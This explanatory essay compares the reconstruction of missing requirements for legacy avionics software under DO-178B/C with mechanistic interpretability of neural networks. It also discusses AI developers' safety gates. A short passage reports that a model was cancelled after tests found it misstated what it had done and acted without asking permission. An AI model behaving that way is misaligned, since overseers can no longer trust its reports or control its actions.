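# Reverse engineering of legacy avionics software as a precedent for neural network interpretability

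## How airborne software is certified and what interpretability researchers do

Aviation authorities sometimes approve flight software whose developers lost or never wrote down its requirements and design, provided someone reconstructs those documents from the code. Engineers call this reverse engineering. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, looks similar because its researchers start with a finished neural network and try to explain its behaviour by the computations inside it. However, it has no rulebook comparable to the one for reverse engineering in aviation, where a regulator can also reject the result. Whether the aviation practice can guide interpretability depends on the details of both, starting with what an ordinary software project must produce when its requirements and design are not missing.

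### Approval and software levels

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains that authorities certify a complete aircraft or engine, including its software, rather than the software on its own. Makers of standard equipment can also get an authorisation for the article itself, and the software inside it then undergoes the same kind of assessment.

Airborne software is usually assessed against DO-178, a document from the American aviation standards body RTCA. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) dates the first edition to 1982, a complete rewrite, DO-178B, to 1992, and an update, DO-178C, to December 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, accepts DO-178 but allows for other routes. An applicant who chooses DO-178 must follow it in all applicable respects, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance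 Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

The amount of work certification requires depends on what a failure could do to the aircraft. Safety engineers consider what would happen if each software function stopped, misbehaved or did something unintended. The last two are often worse than losing the function. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and the accepted figure for its probability is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Rushby explains this figure using a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of roughly 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, the probability of each of those 100 conditions must stay near 10⁻⁹ per hour if none is to occur in the life of the fleet.

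The severity of the worst failure determines the software level, from A (most severe) to E, and the level determines how many objectives the software must meet. The DO-178B counts below come from Rushby, and the DO-178C counts come from *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools. "With independence" means that someone outside the development team must satisfy the objective.

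| Level | Worst effect of failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | DO-178B objectives | DO-178C objectives | With independence (DO-178C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | above 10⁻⁵ | 28 | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rates in the table apply to the aircraft's failure conditions, so they don't mean that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The objectives all concern whether the software is correct, and a higher level means more evidence of correctness. Rushby calls this a conundrum, and notes that why more of this evidence should yield a lower failure rate has received little attention.

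### From system requirement to test

To illustrate the normal order of work, suppose an aircraft needs a warning that sounds when it is below 500 feet with its landing gear up.

- System requirement: the aircraft shall warn the crew when it is below 500 feet with the landing gear up.
- High-level requirement: the software shall turn on the warning horn when measured altitude is below 500 feet and the gear sensor reports "up".
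- Low-level requirement: on every cycle, read `altitude_ft` and `gear_up`; set `horn` to true if `altitude_ft` is less than 500 and `gear_up` is true, and otherwise to false.
- Source code: `horn = (altitude_ft < 500) && gear_up;`
- Tests: 499 feet with the gear up (horn), 500 feet with the gear up (silence), 499 feet with the gear down (silence).

High-level requirements state what the software must do. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from them without further information, which is close to the DO-178C definition quoted in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018). Level D projects can skip low-level requirements because the objectives for them start at Level C.

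Sometimes developers add a requirement that doesn't come from any system-level requirement, which DO-178C calls a derived requirement. For example, if the altimeter reading jitters around 500 feet and makes the horn stutter, they might add a rule that the horn must stay on for at least one second. The developers must pass this requirement to the people who run the system safety assessment, who can judge whether a horn that keeps sounding after its cause has gone creates a new hazard.

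Recorded links, known as traceability, connect the layers in both directions. A link can be as simple as a comment above a function giving the number of the requirement it implements. Code that traces to no requirement may be unnecessary or may do something unwanted, and a requirement that traces to no code probably means that someone forgot to write the code. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, stresses that code without a requirement counts against the applicant even when it works properly. Structural coverage, a measure of which parts of the code the requirement-based tests exercised, provides a further check.

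Holloway and Graydon set out the argument that the certification paperwork is meant to support. At Level D, its two main premises are that the high-level requirements satisfactorily refine the system requirements and that the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. Without the first premise, the software could meet its high-level requirements perfectly and still fail at its intended job. Both premises depend on a separate safety process to supply sound system requirements. DO-178C has no means of correcting a wrong system requirement, such as a horn threshold that should have been 800 feet.

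Development includes writing requirements, design and code and integrating the result, while verification includes reviews, analyses and tests. In *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems*, Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels (2016) surveyed practitioners for the FAA and found that people in the industry blur the two when they talk about reverse engineering. Romanski et al. themselves define reverse engineering as entirely a development activity. Someone who recovers the horn's requirement from its code has supplied a missing document, but that document still needs every review and test.

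### The certification plan and the audits

Before most of this work begins, the applicant writes a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification. It sets out which objectives apply to which parts of the software and how the planned activities will satisfy them. The authority sees the plan early so that any disagreement about method comes up before the applicant has paid for the work.

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011) describe four reviews, which the industry calls stage-of-involvement audits. The first examines the plans and standards. The second typically takes place once at least half of the requirements, design and code have been written and have passed the developer's own review. The third typically takes place once at least half of the verification data has reached the same point. The fourth follows the final build. Reviewers work mainly by sampling. For example, they might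 pick one system requirement and trace it through the code to a test result. The reviewer is often a designated engineering representative, a company employee approved by the FAA.

The number of reviews was never fixed at four, and the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), which replaced the older order, no longer name the four stages. The scope and number of reviews, "if any", now depend on factors such as the software level, the applicant's experience and whether they propose a novel life cycle. A plan to start from finished code and work upwards could well count as novel.

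### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. The first layer takes numbers describing the input, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the new numbers to the next layer. Engineers write the code for these operations but set the weights indirectly. They collect examples, define a loss function (a score for how wrong an output is), and run an optimisation procedure that adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss.

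The horn can serve again, still as an invention. Take a network with a single unit that computes

score = b + w₁ × altitude + w₂ × gear,

where gear is 1 when the wheels are down and 0 when they are up, and the horn sounds if the score is positive. Training on recorded flights might end with b = 9.83, w₁ = −0.0198 and w₂ = −20.4. With the gear up, the score is positive below 9.83 / 0.0198, or about 496 feet. With the gear down it is negative at every altitude. So the network does roughly the right thing, but the number 500 appears nowhere in it. The threshold is a ratio of two weights that nobody chose, and a reader has to do the division to find it. The largest language models already had hundreds of billions of weights in 2022.

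Aravantinos and Diehl tried to match the parts of a neural network project to the DO-178C layers. They keep high-level requirements, since someone still has to say what the network is for. They replace low-level requirements with the training data, the network's architecture and the training settings, because the training software needs these to generate the network. The weights take over part of the role of source code. They also argue that real low-level requirements generally cannot exist for a neural network, because if engineers could break the task down that far, they would have programmed it by hand. This claim is plainly too strong for a horn, though it seems fair for recognising a pedestrian in a photograph.

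*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that a machine-learning model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives, because a learning algorithm set the parameters that determine its behaviour. The paper avoids the problem by aiming for Level D, where the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply.

### Features, circuits and how researchers test them

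Interpretability researchers want to understand what a neural network's weights compute. Their basic unit is the feature, a pattern of activity in the network that represents something. In an image network, one feature might appear whenever the picture contains a car. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that carries out a computation, such as detectors for wheels and windows that feed a detector for cars.

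The definition of a feature is not settled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, calls the concept "central yet elusive". Defining a feature as a property that people can name excludes anything the network represents that people do not understand. Under a broader definition, which allows any function of the input, "car or cat" is as much a feature as "car". A feature may correspond to a single neuron, which is one unit of a layer, or to a direction, which is a particular combination of activity across many neurons.

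Researchers test a claim about a feature or circuit mostly by suppressing or overwriting some of the network's internal activity and checking whether the output changes as it should if the claim is true. In the invented horn network, if w₂ carries the gear position, setting w₂ to zero should make the horn sound below 496 feet even with the wheels down, and it does.

An explanation can pass such a test even when a different account of the mechanism is equally well supported. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines two ways of finding an explanation. One isolates a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then interprets it. The other starts from a candidate algorithm and searches the network for activity that matches its steps. Neither gave a unique answer in the paper's experiments. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit could be interpreted in several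 ways, and several algorithms matched the same network.

### The comparison with compiled programs

The comparison between interpretability and software reverse engineering comes from interpretability researchers themselves. Chris Olah, whom Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei credits with one of the first systematic attempts to understand the inside of neural networks, set it out in June 2022 in an informal note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The note compares a network's weights to a compiled binary, the machine-level form of a program that a compiler produces from source code. It compares the network's architecture to the processor that runs the binary, its internal activity to the program's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a single variable.

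Nobody can understand a large network by checking its response to every possible input, because the number of inputs grows exponentially with their size. Programmers have the same problem with ordinary software and avoid it by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on all inputs. A network's weights are also a finite description. But to understand an instruction such as `y = x + 5`, a reader has to know what `x` and `y` represent, and a compiled binary usually lacks the names. The reverse engineer has to divide memory into variables and then work out what each one represents. The equivalent step for a network is splitting its activity into parts that people can understand separately. Olah considers this arguably the central task of interpretability, and expects the whole job to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

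That comparison is about understanding how a program works, not about requirements, safety levels or approval. It also starts a layer lower than avionics projects normally do. The vast majority of the practitioners who responded to Romanski and colleagues began from source code, which still has variable names and often comments.

Other work has come close to the avionics comparison. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies interpretability tools to a network that locates key points in images for landing an aircraft. It starts from the problem that assurance for such networks is often reduced to a score on held-out data, whereas DO-178C accepts testing as only one part of verification. It aims to certify a new component whose developers are available. Zietsman also applies DO-178C's requirements to AI, but to the written instructions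 that govern an AI system, arguing that the requirements cannot transfer to the system itself. Nobody appears to have compared interpretability with the recovery of lost requirements from old flight code, so that comparison has to be judged on its merits, without support from earlier literature.

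## When regulators accept reconstructed requirements

Permission to reconstruct missing requirements comes from one short provision of DO-178B, and its scope depends on the definition of reverse engineering, which differs between DO-178B and DO-178C. *Reverse engineering of software life cycle data in certification projects* (Rierson and Lingberg, 2003) quotes the DO-178B definition as "the method of extracting software design information from the source code". Rierson's *Reverse Engineering* gives the DO-178C definition as "the process of developing higher level software data from existing software data".

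The 2011 definition is broader than the 1992 one. It includes working out high-level requirements from existing low-level ones, which the 1992 definition arguably leaves out because the engineer extracts nothing from source code. It also includes turning machine code back into source code.

Romanski and colleagues identify reverse engineering by where the information came from. Writing low-level requirements counts as reverse engineering if the writer could see the code, but not if the code already existed and the writer never saw it, even though the documents appeared in an unusual order. Romanski and colleagues recommend assuming that some reverse engineering took place when a project's records don't show which case applies.

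### What section 12.1.4 allows

The provision is item d of section 12.1.4, which deals with upgrading a development baseline. Suppose a company developed the gear warning horn to Level C, and an aircraft maker now wants to use the same code where a failure would be catastrophic. The old records don't contain the evidence that Level A requires. Under item d, the company may use reverse engineering to regenerate the missing or inadequate life cycle data, but it still has to meet every Level A objective.

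Section 5.2.1a of DO-178B also seems to forbid this practice. Under that section, the architecture and the low-level requirements "are developed from the high-level requirements". Romanski and colleagues point out that a team that wrote its low-level requirements from code cannot comply with that sentence, however good those requirements are.

The conflict is narrow, though. In the summary tables at the back of DO-178B, the same objective reads only "Low-level requirements are developed". The matching verification objective is that low-level requirements comply with high-level ones, and a reviewer can check this without knowing which came first. Romanski and colleagues found no bias towards either direction in the sections on life cycles and planning. They recommended extra guidance on 5.2.1a and left the effect of DO-178C for later work. Until the authorities provide that guidance, an applicant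 needs a certifier who is willing to put 12.1.4 ahead of 5.2.1a.

### How legacy software gets there

The FAA's 2017 circular on DO-178 contains a procedure for legacy software, which the agency has already approved under an earlier edition of the standard. The applicant first reviews the software's service history and must resolve any safety-related difficulties, airworthiness directives or open problem reports that could matter in the new installation.

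The software level comes next. Levels A to D mean the same in DO-178B and DO-178C, but DO-178A had three numbered levels, and the original DO-178 sorted software into critical, essential and non-essential. The FAA supplies a conversion table in which, for example, software developed to Level 2 of DO-178A satisfies Levels B, C and D, but not Level A.

What happens after that depends on the answer:

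- If the old level is high enough and the applicant leaves the software unmodified, the original approval can stand. Nobody has to recover anything.
- If the old level is high enough but the applicant wants to change the software, they analyse what the change affects and verify those parts again. They can keep working to the old edition, provided they have maintained the original plans, processes and development environment and can still use them. Otherwise they must bring their processes up to DO-178C.
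- If the old level is too low, the applicant must upgrade the development baseline using section 12.1.4. This is where reverse engineering comes in.

An applicant has to reconstruct requirements when somebody wants to rely on the software more heavily than its evidence supports, not merely because the old paperwork is thin by current standards. This procedure doesn't cover a library that was never approved, and the FAA asks applicants with unusual cases to coordinate with the certification office. Reverse engineers often work on such software. Half of those who answered a survey by Romanski and colleagues had used the method on commercial off-the-shelf products.

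The FAA issued the circular on 21 July 2017 to replace a 2013 version. It may still be the current edition in 2026, but this is unconfirmed.

### The authorities' concerns

After a number of applicants proposed reverse engineering, each with a different process, regulators set out their worries in CAST-18, a position paper dated June 2003. It came from the Certification Authorities Software Team, an international group of regulators that first met in 1990 to comment on the draft of DO-178B. According to the FAA's *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)*, a page last updated in 2023, the team's papers were "neither policy nor guidance documents". The group has been inactive since October 2016, and the FAA has removed the links to its old papers.

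This account therefore relies on the study by Romanski and colleagues, mainly its Appendix D. The appendix cites specific sections of CAST-18 for some concerns and draws others from the literature, the survey and the researchers' own experience, so not every concern below can be attributed to CAST-18.

One concern that the appendix traces to CAST-18 is failure to disclose reverse engineering. A company's plans may describe ordinary development while its engineers are writing requirements from finished code. The authority then learns of this only after the company has done much of the work, which it may have to repeat. Romanski and colleagues suggest a separate reverse engineering plan, which the applicant introduces in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification. They warn against waiting until the accomplishment summary, the document that closes a project, to explain the process.

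The appendix also cites CAST-18 for a more basic doubt about whether reverse engineering is viable, since it might undermine the confidence that ordinary development provides. Finished projects address this doubt better than an argument about method can, and Romanski and colleagues could point to thirteen that won approval. A related concern in CAST-18 is weak abstraction, where the recovered requirements are so close to the code that they add nothing to it.

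If programmers keep changing the code while someone else writes requirements from it, the requirements will describe a mixture of versions. Romanski and colleagues therefore want the code frozen and identified before the work starts. This reverses the order of baselines in ordinary development, so the code comes first, then the low-level requirements, then the high-level ones. Proper baselines also make concealment harder, because they show when each document existed.

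Reconstruction also needs people who know things that aren't in the code. Romanski and colleagues want subject matter experts on both the aircraft system and the source code, and doubt that one person will usually know enough about both. In ordinary development, the people who write the requirements bring this knowledge at the start, but a reverse engineering team has to find it.

Engineers can trace a requirement written from a function back to that function almost automatically. It is much harder to trace the requirement up to something the aircraft needs, and nothing in the code guarantees that such a link exists.

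Derived requirements are easy to miss for a similar reason. If the reverse engineer finds the horn's one-second timer in the code and records it as an ordinary requirement, the people responsible for the safety assessment may never learn that a programmer added it. Programmers often add checks that no requirement mentions, such as a test for an invalid memory address. Romanski and colleagues would have the reverse engineer record every such check as a low-level requirement, so that it gets tested and reviewed like the rest.

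Requirements reconstructed from code can be incomplete if an interface changed after the code was written. Romanski and colleagues give the example of a status value that can be red or green. A programmer writes code for both cases, and someone later adds amber to the interface but never updates the code, so the software's response to amber is undefined. The interface specification would reveal the omission, but an engineer who reads only the code will write requirements for just red and green, and every higher-level document derived from them will also omit amber.

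Several of these problems can also occur in ordinary development, but the protection against them differs. A programmer working from requirements can usually assume that the requirements are right and that any mismatch is a fault in the code. A reverse engineer may know little about whether the original code was correct.

### How certifiers treated real projects

The FAA commissioned the study partly because certifiers had been judging proposals case by case. The study's co-author Mike DeWalt described the existing guidance as "misunderstood and not applied uniformly" when Verocel, a company that carries out such reconstructions, announced the contract (Verocel, 2009).

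The survey went out in July 2010 to lists and online groups with 3,995 names, many of them probably duplicates. It drew 162 responses about software. Roughly 30% came from certifiers, here meaning both regulators and designated engineering representatives. Respondents averaged 16 years of experience in software development. Forty percent, or about 65 people, had worked on at least one project that used reverse engineering, mostly at Levels A and B.

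Romanski and colleagues state in their conclusions that a majority of respondents had used the method, which doesn't fit the 40% figure. The claim does hold for the smaller group of 65 engineers who answered a question about approved or proposed projects, 44 of whom said yes.

Developers reported that certifiers initially rejected fewer than 5% of their reverse engineering projects. Yet 18% of certifiers said they reject any project that contains reverse engineering. Romanski and colleagues assume that developers whose projects were initially rejected supplied more documents and later won approval. Another possibility is that developers learned which certifiers would refuse and left reverse engineering out of the plans they sent to those certifiers. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

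The study also reports that only one reverse engineering project never gained approval. This figure looks unreliable, because the chart it seems to come from sorts 70 respondents by how many approved projects they had worked on, and one of them chose "none". The single failure would then be a person with no approved projects rather than a project that an authority rejected. Romanski and colleagues advise treating it as a possible anomaly.

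The survey gives stronger evidence that authorities treat these projects inconsistently. Fewer than 45% of the certifiers who approved such projects had used CAST-18, and 53% of the certifiers had approved an applicant who showed only that the project met DO-178B's objectives. Developers said that in 38% of projects the authority asked for interpretations, constraints or data beyond what DO-178B describes, and most approved projects had to change their plans. Developers disagreed about the FAA's written guidance, with most calling it either ample or insufficient.

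The survey also did not establish whether reconstructed software is worse. When asked whether such projects have more problems than others, 27 engineers said about the same number, 13 said more and 7 said fewer. Romanski and colleagues admit that the question was badly worded, because "problems" could mean trouble with the process or faults in the software. The sample was probably also biased, because people with a stake in the method had more reason to reply and 380 of the names came from Verocel's own mailing list.

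The rates therefore deserve little weight, but it is believable that certifiers in aviation often approved reverse engineering, including for the most critical software, and that they relied on individual judgement without shared written criteria. This practice is a less settled precedent for interpretability than a rule would be.

### Whether a network stays the same for long enough

Two of the conditions can be applied to neural networks now, because they don't depend on how well anyone understands the network. One is that the product is stable.

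In a literal sense, a trained network easily meets the requirement for a fixed baseline. Its weights are a file of numbers that anyone who holds it can copy exactly. They can also compute the file's cryptographic hash, a short string that will almost certainly differ if a single weight differs. Researchers can then prove that the network they studied is the one in use. For a commercial AI product, the baseline must also include the software that runs the network, the standing instructions it receives and the tools it can call, because these all affect what it does. Developers can freeze these too.

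Lifespan is the harder problem. Rushby's illustrative fleet flew for 33 years, and a reconstruction that takes a year or two can pay for itself over that time. AI companies replace their models much faster. In August 2026, OpenAI was still preparing a model called Astra. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the company had planned to release a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as early as October, but cancelled that release in late September. A year-long reconstruction of one version could easily finish after customers had moved on to another.

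This would matter less if the work carried over from one version to the next. In aviation, engineers carry work over by analyzing what a change affects. If the horn's threshold moves from 500 feet to 800, the engineer edits one number in the code, updates the requirements that mention it and reruns the tests, but can keep the rest of the earlier work.

Now retrain the one-unit horn network from the previous section on flights where the horn should sound below 800 feet. The weights might go from

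b = 9.83, w₁ = −0.0198, w₂ = −20.4

to

b = 15.7, w₁ = −0.0197, w₂ = −31.5.

The new threshold is 15.7 / 0.0197, or about 797 feet, and the horn still stays silent with the gear down. Changing one fact about the task changed all three numbers. A reader can repeat the division when there are only three numbers, but in a network with hundreds of billions of weights, a list of the changed ones would be almost no help in working out which parts of an old explanation still hold. Researchers would need a way to show that a feature or circuit from the old network does the same job in the new one, or they would have to start again.

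Short model lifespans are a commercial choice, and a regulator could require longer ones as a condition of approval. A company that builds a landing aid around a small network could freeze the network for as long as it freezes the rest of its avionics. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can keep using that version after its developer has replaced it. However, a network that is still in training offers no fixed product to describe, because its weights change at every step.

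### Whether developers disclose their approach in advance

Disclosure is the other condition, and leading AI developers have begun to do something that looks like it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, an organised, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. Its guidelines are a starting point that it expects to revise.

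OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes checks at later stages. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. This account relies on a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review covering both the model and its safeguards. Before employees can use it outside an isolated environment, OpenAI tests how well it follows its developers' intentions and how easily others can monitor it. Some of those tests replay records of past coding work. Models undergo further tests before public release, and the most capable ones also go to outside testers. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model.

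Zeff reports that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

These gates resemble the transition criteria in an avionics plan, which must be met before the next stage of work begins. The two are less alike in who decides, because an aviation applicant submits its plan to an outside authority that can object to it. At OpenAI, an internal safety group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outside testers contribute evidence, but in this account OpenAI still decides whether to proceed.

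The law calls for some disclosure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses and reduces severe risks under California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, for risks from models evading oversight, some that it uses only internally. It is therefore closer to a company's standing procedures than to an aviation plan, which commits one applicant to particular methods for one product.

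The evidence also differs in kind. A reverse engineering plan explains how the applicant will recover a description of the software and show that the description is right. The reviews that 日本時事新聞 describes rely on behavioural tests, monitoring, isolation and controls on use. OpenAI acknowledges that alignment alone can't yet be trusted to prevent harm during research, so it relies on containment and monitoring at that stage. This may well be sensible, but the company has disclosed a plan for managing a system whose workings remain largely unexplained.

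Interpretability researchers could adopt aviation's practice of planning before the work starts, without waiting for a regulator or a scientific advance. They would identify the exact network, name the behaviour they want to explain, choose their methods and write down what result would count as failure. This is particularly useful when several explanations can fit the same network, because a researcher who sets the criteria afterwards can choose whichever explanation looks best. However, reviewers would have no agreed set of objectives to judge the plan against, and aviation authorities need such objectives to be able to refuse approval.

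## How a reconstruction project is carried out and what it finds

Engineers who reconstruct avionics requirements work upwards in layers, from the code to a description that an expert on the aircraft can judge. Romanski and colleagues described a process for this, compared it with two finished projects and analysed the problem reports from thirteen. They found very little other published research on using the method for safety-critical software, so their study is the main evidence. Every project in it came from Verocel, the company Romanski led.

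### From frozen code to an expert's verdict

Suppose a team receives the code for the gear warning horn without any requirements, and that the programmer wrote the main line like this:

`horn = (altitude_ft < 500) & gear_up;`

A configuration manager first freezes the existing version of the software so that anyone can retrieve an exact copy later. The team then adopts a coding standard, a set of rules for writing code, so that the engineers who read the software have something to check it against.

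Next, a requirements developer writes low-level requirements from the code. For this line, the requirement would be to turn the horn on when altitude is below 500 feet and the gear is up. While writing it, the developer notices that the line uses `&`, which combines two numbers bit by bit, where the standard requires `&&`, which tests whether both conditions hold. Both versions work if the gear sensor reports "up" as 1, but if it reports "up" as 2, `&` always gives 0 and the horn never sounds.

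The developer raises a problem report immediately, because the formal review of the code against its requirements can't start until the team has frozen the requirements too. Romanski and colleagues give a similar example, in which a programmer joined conditions with arithmetic operators. In another, a function uses a memory address without checking that it is valid.

The requirements developer can also use any surviving documents, such as interface specifications, and links each requirement to its code when writing the requirement. An architecture developer works out how the parts of the program fit together. Romanski and colleagues also list a source code developer, who either wrote the program without full requirements or turns machine code back into source code. In Verocel's process, the customer makes any changes to the code.

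Engineers in a verification role then review the code and the requirements, first separately and then against each other. The comparison can reveal a fault in either one, since nobody has yet established that the code is right. The reviewers check whether the code does more than the requirements call for, or less, and whether the translation between the two is correct. The team repeats the procedure one layer up, writing high-level requirements from the low-level ones. A quality assurer audits whether everyone is following the plan.

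These reviews can show that the high-level requirements describe the code accurately, but if the code is faulty, the requirements will be too. A subject matter expert therefore compares the requirements with what the system ought to do. The expert may work from system requirements, the specification of a similar product, or only their own knowledge. For a tangent function, they might ask how it handles an input that isn't a valid number, or how precise the result is where the tangent grows without limit. Some of the resulting problem reports turn out to be questions rather than faults, but the team keeps them as a record of what it discussed with the expert.

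A team can start on the next layer before finishing the current one for the whole program. In a mathematical library, for example, it can write and review the requirements one function at a time until every function has them. If the code needs so many corrections that the requirements keep changing, Romanski and colleagues advise stopping the reconstruction and debugging the code first.

### The Ada runtime library on the Boeing 787

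The most fully documented of these projects involved a runtime library for Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems. For some language features, such as mathematical functions, a compiler relies on ready-made code from a library instead of translating the feature directly into machine code. The library code runs on the aircraft along with the application, so it needs the same evidence as the application.

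The library came with GNAT, an open-source Ada compiler maintained by AdaCore, which GNAT's authors founded. The library's source code was publicly available, but without the life cycle data that DO-178B requires. Smiths Aerospace, now part of GE Aviation, hired Verocel to produce that data for a reduced version of the library. The FAA accepted the result for use with applications up to Level A on the Boeing 787.

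A general-purpose library has no aircraft requirements of its own, so Verocel based the high-level requirements on the Ada 95 Reference Manual and on a profile describing the subset of Ada that Level A and B applications could use. The manual defines what each language feature must do. Verocel recovered the architecture and the low-level requirements from the source code, consulting the same two documents.

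Verocel's standards separate requirements for expected behaviour from what it calls implementation requirements, which follow the structure of the code closely and include boundary conditions and checks against bad input. Verocel's engineers could not deduce some things from the code, such as how precise the mathematical functions had to be.

Verocel also wrote the tests from the finished requirements, as in an ordinary project. It ran them on a test harness and measured structural coverage with its own tools, which it had qualified for the purpose.

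AdaCore had written the code and supported the project throughout. Because documents recovered from code might not match the original intent, the certification plan called for AdaCore's staff to review them alongside Verocel's. AdaCore's experts raised issues, which were recorded as problem reports. The completed package then went through four stage-of-involvement audits, and several designated engineering representatives approved it.

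Romanski and colleagues later compared the project with their recommended process and found it consistent, but they also found some gaps in Verocel's paperwork. The company's standing plans did not describe the role of subject matter experts, and its requirements standard seemed to assume ordinary development. The checklist for reviewing requirements had no question about whether the requirements followed the code too closely. The project plans never used the term "reverse engineering", although the certification plan referred to "re-engineering".

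This project is good evidence that a team can reconstruct Level A documents for a library, but weaker evidence that one can recover lost intent, because the language manual already stated what most of the library was for. An old flight-control program might have no such manual, and its original developers might be gone.

### Two logic devices and recovery from machine code

Verocel's other case study involved two programmable logic devices, chips whose circuits engineers configure by writing code. The chips managed the connections between components in a military aircraft system. They were subject to Level B of DO-254, the counterpart of DO-178B for electronic hardware.

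The original plan was for the customer to write the requirements and design and for Verocel to verify them. The project became reverse engineering when the requirements proved inadequate and the customer asked Verocel to write low-level ones from the code. The certification plan never mentioned this change, which appeared only in the summary at the end of the project. The customer's expert on the devices left partway through, and the replacement knew the system less well. By then, Verocel's engineers had learned enough to suggest changes themselves.

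They also found a weakness that laboratory tests had not exposed. The code relied on two signals arriving in order, first the data and then a notice that the data was ready. If both arrived at the same time, it processed them as if they had arrived in order. Temperature and variations between components could shift the timing, so Verocel asked for a safety margin. The customer was reluctant to change a working system, and Verocel refused to support the audits until the customer fixed the problem.

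In both case studies, the engineers started from code that a person had written. The survey by Romanski and colleagues suggests this is normal. Of the 61 people who answered a question about recovering source code from machine code, 55 (90%) had done none. Of the 64 who answered a question about writing low-level requirements from source code, 53 had written at least some that way, and 22 had written more than half. Romanski and colleagues think the few who started from machine code were probably converting libraries or hardware interface code into assembly language, a readable form of machine instructions, but they admit the question was too imprecise to confirm this.

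The avionics record therefore says little about recovering meaning from a compiled binary, which is the task that Olah compares to interpretability.

### The record of thirteen projects

Romanski and colleagues also analysed Verocel's problem reports from thirteen projects completed over about eleven years. They left out variants of the same project for the same customer because these might have skewed the results. The projects contained 251,326 lines of code, an average of about 19,000 each, not counting blank lines, comments and lines with only a bracket or a keyword. About 61% of the code was Level A, 38% was Level B and the rest was Level C. Designated engineering representatives approved roughly two thirds of the projects on the FAA's behalf, and the US Department of Defense approved the others.

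Verocel grades problems on four levels. Level 1 problems must be fixed, and Level 2 problems should be fixed unless the team justifies leaving them. For example, a Level 2 problem might be a square root function that returns a wrong value for negative numbers, in a program that never passes it a negative number. The lower two levels cover problems such as misleading comments and bad indentation. Romanski and colleagues counted only the top two levels, which made up about half of all reports. They counted 2,064 such reports, or about 8 per thousand lines.

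| How the problem came to light | All serious reports | Errors in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis, mostly while writing requirements | 1,108 (54%) | 849 (58%) |
| Observation while working on something else | 168 (8%) | 108 (7%) |
| Review | 315 (15%) | 150 (10%) |
| Tests based on requirements | 364 (18%) | 303 (21%) |
| Structural coverage analysis | 87 (4%) | 38 (3%) |
| System test | 22 (1%) | 16 (1%) |
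| Total | 2,064 | 1,464 |

People found 77% of the serious problems by reading and thinking. More than half were found when an engineer had to write down what the code did, before the formal reviews and tests. The code had already been run and informally tested, so many of the faults that are easy to trigger had probably been removed.

Errors in the code accounted for 71% of the reports. Another 12% were errors in requirements, including vague or wrong requirements that customers had supplied with the code. Another 99 reports, or 5%, were about mistakes in the intended behaviour, and subject matter experts always checked these.

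The percentages don't show that reading finds faults better than testing does. The engineers wrote the requirements first, so the tests could reveal only the faults that remained after that step. Verocel also left most system testing to others, which Romanski and colleagues acknowledge may have skewed the figures. But the table may understate the role of human judgement, because engineers usually found the problems credited to requirement-based tests while they were still writing the tests.

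Customers reported no errors after delivery apart from a few minor ones, which Verocel had already documented and judged inconsequential.

### How good the evidence is

The people who produced these results had a commercial interest in them. Verocel sells verification services, and when it announced the contract in 2009, it said it expected the study to help the FAA form policy on reverse engineering. DeWalt worked for a certification consultancy. Dewi Daniels, who joined for the second phase to validate the recommended process, worked for Verocel's British company. Verocel staff therefore checked a process they had helped to design against their own company's projects, so it is not surprising that the two matched.

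The sample also contains only projects that won approval. It can't show how often reconstructions fail, or whether failed projects followed the same process.

Neither problem much weakens the finding that engineers discover many faults when they write requirements for working code. Verocel had little to gain by inventing faults in its customers' software, and leaving out rejected projects wouldn't create faults in the approved ones. The claim that the finished software was unusually good needs stronger support.

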